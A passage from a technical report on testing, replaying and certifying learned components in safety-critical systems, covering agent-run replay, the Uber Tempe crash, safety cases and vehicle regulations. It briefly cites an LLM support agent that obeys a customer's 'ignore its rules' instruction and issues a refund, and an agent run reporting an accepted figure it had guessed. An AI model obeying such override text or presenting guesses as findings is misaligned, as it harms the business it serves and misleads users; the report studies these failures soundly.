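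Luan and colleagues combine the two kinds of replay. Their tool returns stored answers up to a chosen step and then lets the agents continue live. They tested it on 536 failed runs of web tasks, such as finding information or filling in forms. Restarting from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and replaying up to the failing step reproduced it 81% of the time. The recorded part always matched exactly, but the model and the websites could behave differently afterwards. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests. Most runs also had only two or three earlier steps to replay. When there were at least nine, the advantage over restarting grew from about 10 percentage points to 26.

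Their results also show how easy it is to mistake luck for a repair. Restarting the failed tasks up to three times, without any repair, produced an accepted answer in 6.9% of cases. Correcting the agents once, at a step that looked suspicious, produced one in 20%. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. A restarted run gave the accepted answer, 30%, but its output stated that the figure was based on general weather patterns because the run hadn't found the data. Chance can also turn a success into a failure. When the team reran 54 successful tasks three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

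### When repaired software acts differently

The easiest way to test a repair is log replay, which means running the new software on the recorded sensor data. This works well for perception. If glare caused errors in TaxiNet's estimates of the aircraft's position, engineers can run the repaired network on the same images and check whether its estimates are right.

Replaying recorded pictures stops working once the new software steers differently. Suppose the original aircraft drifted to the right at half a metre per second, and the repaired version steers back towards the line. Two seconds later, the repaired aircraft should be at least a metre to the left of where the camera took the next recorded picture. But that picture still shows the aircraft drifting right. The network correctly detects the drift, and the controller keeps steering left. If the team calculates the aircraft's path from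 these commands, it may find that the repaired aircraft leaves the taxiway on the left. The team cannot judge the repair from this result, because a real camera would have shown the aircraft returning to the line.

To go further, the team has to simulate from the log. The recording sets the starting position, the light and the surrounding traffic, and the simulator renders new images from wherever the aircraft goes, so the result is only as reliable as the simulator. In a driving test, if the tested car brakes earlier than before, a recorded car behind it that keeps to its old path will run into it. A simulated driver can react to the braking, but then the result depends on how realistic that driver is.

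Before testing the repair, the team should replay the log through the old software in simulation and confirm that it still fails. If it doesn't, the simulation is missing whatever caused the failure, and the new software could pass even if the repair doesn't work.

One simulation from the log is not enough to judge a repair if chance affects the outcome. The team can restore the state from, say, five seconds before the aircraft left the taxiway, and run the old and new versions 100 times each with different gusts and sensor noise. If the old version leaves the taxiway in 80 runs and the new one in 5, the repair has probably helped. Using the same 100 seeds for both versions makes the comparison fairer, because each pair of runs then has the same gusts and noise.

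Shah uses repeated runs of this kind to find which step caused a language-model agent to fail. In his example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out an earlier decision, so blaming it would lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. Shah's tool goes back to one step, makes the model choose again and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to measure how often the outcome is still bad.

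Choosing again at an early step also changes every random choice after it, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, because that is the last point at which the agent could have avoided the failure.

Mahale keeps the later random numbers the same as in the original run, so the measured effect of a step with no influence is exactly zero. He compared the two methods on an artificial four-step example in which a lookup suggests an action and a tool call usually carries it out. The results differed in 52 of 60 runs, because Shah's method traced the fault to the tool call and Mahale's usually traced it to the lookup. I think both results are useful, but for different questions.

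Shah's method finds the last chance to prevent the failure, while Mahale's finds the step whose own choice made the difference, so an investigator should state which of the two they are reporting. A step that scores zero in Mahale's method may still have contributed to the failure, because in about one run in ten the lookup's direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancelled out exactly.

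### The Uber crash and what recorders keep

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct what the driving system had perceived, and published the result in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

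| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | Classified her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
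| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, and began a one-second delay meant to prevent false alarms |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Investigators could tell from the logs that the radar detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away. Without the logs, they might have assumed that the sensors missed her in the dark. At 44 miles per hour, the car could have stopped in about 28 metres with firm braking. The fault was in how the system predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she was walking across the road. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

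The one-second delay made the crash worse. When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from her. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the speed at impact to about 8 m/s, but the car hit her at about 17 m/s.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software. The company told investigators that the new version recognised her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is a legitimate use of log replay because the recorded data still match what the car would have sensed up to the moment the new software braked. Simulation is needed to estimate what would have happened after that.

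Investigators needed more than the driving logs to explain the crash. Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver had been looking down, and phone records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers.

International rules require much less data than this reconstruction used, and less than a manufacturer needs to replay a crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's constant attention, requires a recorder for events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. Regulation 160 requires a separate crash recorder, which stores data such as the car's speed over the last five seconds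 before a crash. In Tempe, a five-second recording would have missed the first radar detection. Neither regulation requires the camera images or the system's classifications to be recorded, so these recorders can help to show whether the driver or the system was in control and how fast the car was going, but not why the system failed to brake.

Mahale finds a similar gap in the EU's AI Act. From December 2027 the Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, but the logs won't have to show how a system's parts interacted in a particular decision.

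Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the recording. NovaFabric signs and timestamps each recording, and it detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. Someone with the signing key could still sign a false recording.

### Repeatable tests and varied use

An exact replay can show why one run failed, but not how often runs fail. Replaying a failed run 1,000 times gives 1,000 failures that count as only one observation. To estimate how often Apollo hits the waiting car, a team needs fresh runs. Four crashes in 20 such runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%.

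Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic language models for a related reason. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt may seem safe in a test even if other answers it could give in use are dangerous. They report that testing one answer per prompt underestimates the risk of rare harmful answers, and they would prefer that developers measure the whole range of answers.

They are right about the measurement, but a team can have both variety and repeatability. SGLang's deterministic mode can still choose tokens at random, with a seed determining the choice. A team can run a prompt with 2,995 different seeds, which is enough to bound the failure rate at one in 1,000 if none fails. If seed 1,846 gives a dangerous answer, the team can reproduce that answer exactly by using that seed again.

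The objection is stronger when a test removes variation that remains in deployment. If a team tests a model with batch-invariant kernels and then deploys it without them, users may get answers that no test could have produced. The team should either deploy the deterministic version or test the ordinary version under realistic load.

Timing raises the same problem for vehicles. If Huai and colleagues had fixed the order in which Apollo's messages arrived, each of the 187 unreliable collisions would probably have happened every time or not at all. Those that disappeared from the tests could still happen on the road, where nobody controls the order. The runs used to estimate a failure rate should therefore include the delays that occur in service. A team can let the delays vary naturally and record them, or sample from measured delays with a saved seed.

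## Combining the evidence into a safety case and judging it

Replaying a run can confirm that a repair fixed one fault, but the team must still decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. It does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team splits one main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the main one.

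Suppose a team wants to claim that TaxiNet's aircraft leaves the taxiway in fewer than one run in 1,000, in daylight and without snow.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Supported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The final version rarely leaves the taxiway in simulation | 2,995 simulated runs without a failure | Below 0.1% |
| A run that passes in simulation rarely fails in reality | 299 of those runs repeated on a real taxiway without a failure | Below 1% |
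| The simulated mix of light and weather matches real use | Airport records | No figure |
| The aircraft doesn't taxi by itself at night or in snow | Operating rules and tests of a monitor | No figure |

As in the earlier comparison of simulated and real runs, the first two rates add up to 1.1%, so the evidence supports a claim of about one failure in 90 runs, well short of the team's target.

### A worked example: emergency braking

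*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that assembles safety cases and calculates the final probability. Engineers describe each part of the system with a contract, which specifies how the part will behave if certain assumptions hold. The main example is a car that must brake automatically to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front.

| Part | Promise | Evidence | Probability that it holds in a run |
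|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The distance estimate is within 0.1 metres | Sensor guarantees, a proof and simulation | At least 95.59% |
| Controller | The car brakes fully when it is too close | Proof | 100% |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a set amount at each step | Assumed, as if from separate tests | At least 99% |
| Speedometer | The speed reading is correct | Assumed | 100% |

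The car has three distance sensors and uses the median of their readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. Whenever two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the radar reads 20.05, the laser 19.93 and the camera 26, the median is 20.05. Vin and colleagues proved the claims about the median and the controller in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

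Both guarantees apply in 35% of situations, and the tool counts those as safe without simulating them. It spends all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. To combine perception with braking, it uses the union bound:

$$P(\text{both hold}) \ge p_1 + p_2 - 1 = 0.9559 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.9459$$

The two failure rates are at most 4.41% and 1%, so the combined failure rate is at most 5.41%, however the failures are related. This means a success rate of at least 94.59%. Each individual bound has a confidence level of 99.9%, and the combined bound has 99.8%. Eight hours of simulating the perception system in all situations, without the sensor guarantees, gave a lower bound of only 91.55% on the success rate. Vin and colleagues report that their method beat that figure within 15 minutes.

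However, the paper's results are inconsistent. In the test without the guarantees, 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%) broke the perception promise. If the true rate were at most 4.41%, as stated in the improved case, we would expect at most about 158 failures, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The improved analysis should have simulated only the harder situations, yet its failure rate was lower, at 5.4%. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes break their guarantees, or the second set of runs included easy situations by mistake. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 91.55% is the safer figure to use.

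Even 94.59% would allow one run in 18 to fail. The 99% assumed for the brakes also caps the result, however well the perception system performs.

### The drone, and proofs written by AI

The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind and must keep clear of the wall and the ground. Satellite positioning and a camera-based system estimate its position. Assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands, together with proofs, cover 53% of situations. Eight hours of ordinary simulation produced 1,752 runs without a failure, which gave a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of a safe run. The combined method simulated 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and raised the bound to 99.81%. Both bounds hold at 99.9% confidence.

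The possible failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19% because the proofs removed about half of the situations from the test. To reach one failure in a million with the same number of simulated runs, the proofs would have to cover about 99.97% of situations, and aviation's strictest targets are far lower than one in a million.

Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, although the two examples are similarly complex. Engineers don't have to trust the agent, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove, and Lean checks every proof and would normally reject a faulty one. Neither program can check whether the engineers wrote the right contract.

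Both systems are simplified. The braking example adds random error to the true distance instead of processing camera images. Neither car goes faster than 5.4 metres per second, about the speed of a bicycle. A faster car ahead would break the contract's assumptions. The contract counts as satisfied whenever its assumptions are false, so a reviewer has to check how often they hold in real use. The bounds apply only to the simulated systems.

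### When two safeguards fail together

Adding failure rates is right when every part has to work. When a monitor backs up a network, an accident requires both to fail, and multiplying their failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one condition makes both fail, as yellow runway lines did with TaxiNet and its failure detector.

Suppose a network and its monitor use the same camera, and low sun affects both:

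| Light | Share of runs | Network makes a dangerous error | Monitor can't detect it | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Other | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| All runs | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

Multiplying the overall rates, 0.1% and 1%, gives one accident in 100,000 runs. The true rate is one in 4,000, or 25 times higher, and almost all the accidents happen in low sun. The correct formula is

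$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{monitor fails} \mid \text{network fails})$$

The last term, about 25% here, is the monitor's failure rate in runs where the network fails. To show that this rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, the team needs 299 network failures, all caught by the monitor. At one network failure per 1,000 runs, that takes about 300,000 ordinary runs. Guided searches find failures faster, but those failures may not have the same mix of causes as failures in service.

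Without evidence of how often the monitor and the component it checks fail together, the team can only claim that they do so no more often than the more reliable of the two fails. In this example, the team therefore can't claim that the monitor reduces risk. Giving the monitor a different sensor helps, provided the same conditions don't affect both sensors. Fog, for example, can blind both a camera and a laser scanner.

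### What the rules for cars require

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving, in two versions with the same technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the US, China and Canada can choose to adopt into national law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, predicts that the US almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules.

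Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote. The forum established the global template on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but the template isn't binding in any country until that country passes its own rules.

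Manufacturers must write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and run an audited safety management system (the company's procedures for managing safety from design to retirement). They must also monitor the vehicles in service and record safety data. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that they must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit performance data every year. The rules are also written for software that doesn't keep learning while it drives, so an assessor can examine a fixed version.

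The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance limits. The average death rate is probably too lenient a benchmark, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Two manufacturers could choose different benchmarks and both claim to comply. In November 2026 the forum's working group submitted guidance on applying the rules, including how to structure a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as final validation of the technology.

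The rules can expose gaps in a team's testing. An annex to the draft describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so a team whose detector usually missed animals, as Esen and Liao's did, would have to address that weakness.

Industry standards give more detailed guidance. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case itself. According to the National Academies, it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including those about design decisions and test procedures. ISO/PAS 8800 supports the part of the argument about training data, and ISO/PAS 34506 supports the part about the simulator.

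### Where aviation stands

Aviation has no equivalent yet. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are drafting a joint standard, which they will publish as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. The first release won't cover the two most critical software levels, so a team building a component at those levels has to agree on a method with the regulator.

Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are adapting existing safety principles instead of replacing them. Their work covers data quality, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. According to the article, manufacturers will probably seek approval first for narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly. Collins Aerospace's altitude network fits that description much better than TaxiNet.

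### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies' 2025 report concludes that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards, because their statistical methods give little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. This is a committee's judgement, but it is consistent with TaxiNet's results, which varied with the time of day.

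The committee expects learned components to keep making errors, partly because sensors never capture everything. It therefore wants systems to act cautiously when they are uncertain. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and get a better look. To do this, the car needs an accurate measure of its uncertainty. When it predicts where a pedestrian is heading with 99% confidence, it should be right 99% of the time.

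The committee also wants teams to specify how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary, for example in the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. Testers should change the backgrounds of pictures to check for misleading shortcuts, such as the bear classifier's reliance on snow. They should work separately from the developers and collect their own data.

No safety case can guarantee before launch that a detector of unfamiliar objects will work in service. The detector works only if the unfamiliar objects in its tests resemble those that later appear in service, and nobody can check that in advance. Detectors that decide whether the system is within its operating conditions have a similar problem. The committee therefore recommends that the team continually find new situations in service, collect data on them and retrain the component, although each retraining makes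 some of the earlier evidence out of date.

### What to verify again after an update

Vin and colleagues argue that splitting a system into parts saves work because only the parts that changed need new tests. This holds for a proof that covers every possible run, but it is less reliable for test results, because a new controller changes the inputs the network receives.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
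|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Network proofs, error tables, counted runs, tests of the monitor | Hazard analysis, checks of the simulator's physics |
| New steering controller | Controller proofs, closed-loop calculations, counted runs, monitor timing | Proofs about the network alone |
| New airport or weather | Scenario frequencies, simulator checks, error tables, monitor thresholds | Proofs whose stated inputs still cover the new conditions |
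| New processor or software library | Rounding and timing checks, replay tests, a sample of full runs | Proofs about exact arithmetic, hazard analysis |

Before an update, a team should decide what would make it withdraw the new version. It can release the update to a few vehicles first and keep the old version ready. A small trial can catch common new faults but gives little evidence about rare ones.

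### A failure found in service

In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. Waymo had already installed the remedy, a software update, in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such violations since the start of the school year and reported more after the update. In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation.

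Waymo's low crash rate didn't reveal that its cars were passing buses illegally, because a car can do this many times before a child steps out. Much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses, so a company also needs a way to receive reports from outsiders. Mondaq's summary of what manufacturers must report under the UN rules lists collisions and emergency manoeuvres, but not traffic violations that hurt nobody.

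The safety case needed a separate claim about school buses, with its own evidence. If the old software had illegally passed a bus in one encounter out of 50, the team would need 149 encounters in a row without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that the new software's rate was lower. These should be new encounters that vary the road layout, the lighting and the position of the bus.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

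Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

A British inquiry found something similar after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that destroyed it.

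A long safety case can also discourage scrutiny, because few people have time to check hundreds of pages. Assessors paid by the manufacturer have a reason to be lenient.

On the other hand, a team that doesn't write its argument down still relies on one. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C, and it became clear only then how much depended on good requirements. Learned components have no long record of successful use to justify following a fixed list of steps. A written case also lets outsiders check the argument. In the braking example, readers can see the conflicting numbers only because ScenicProver prints its run counts.

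The criticism is a good reason to change who writes and reviews the case. A separate group should have the time, data and authority to argue that the system is unsafe, and the case should include any of the group's objections that remain unanswered. A safety case is compatible with Leveson's approach if a search that finds no faults counts as evidence only when the searchers had a real chance of finding them.

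### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Does the main claim give a failure rate, a unit, a confidence level and the operating conditions?** Ask how the analysis counts runs that fall outside its assumptions.
2. **Does all the evidence come from the version that will go into service?** Compare the hashes of the code and the network's weights.
3. **Which figures did the team prove, measure or assume?** Recalculate the result without each important assumption.
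4. **Do different tests of the same thing agree?** A bound that conflicts with raw test results needs an explanation, even if the average looks good.
5. **Does the argument multiply any failure rates?** Ask how often the second safeguard fails in runs where the first has already failed.
6. **Who chose the test situations?** The developers should not have trained or tuned the system on them.
7. **Which simulated results did someone repeat in reality?** Check that the real runs cover the conditions where the system is weakest.
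8. **What happened to every known failure?** For each one, look for a cause, a repair and fresh tests of similar situations.
9. **Does the fallback work in every phase of use?** Look for tests in which the alarm came late or the fallback itself was impaired.
10. **Which evidence did the last update invalidate?** The team should be able to list it and show the new results.
11. **What would make the team stop using the system?** Look for a threshold set in advance and a named person with the authority to act on it.
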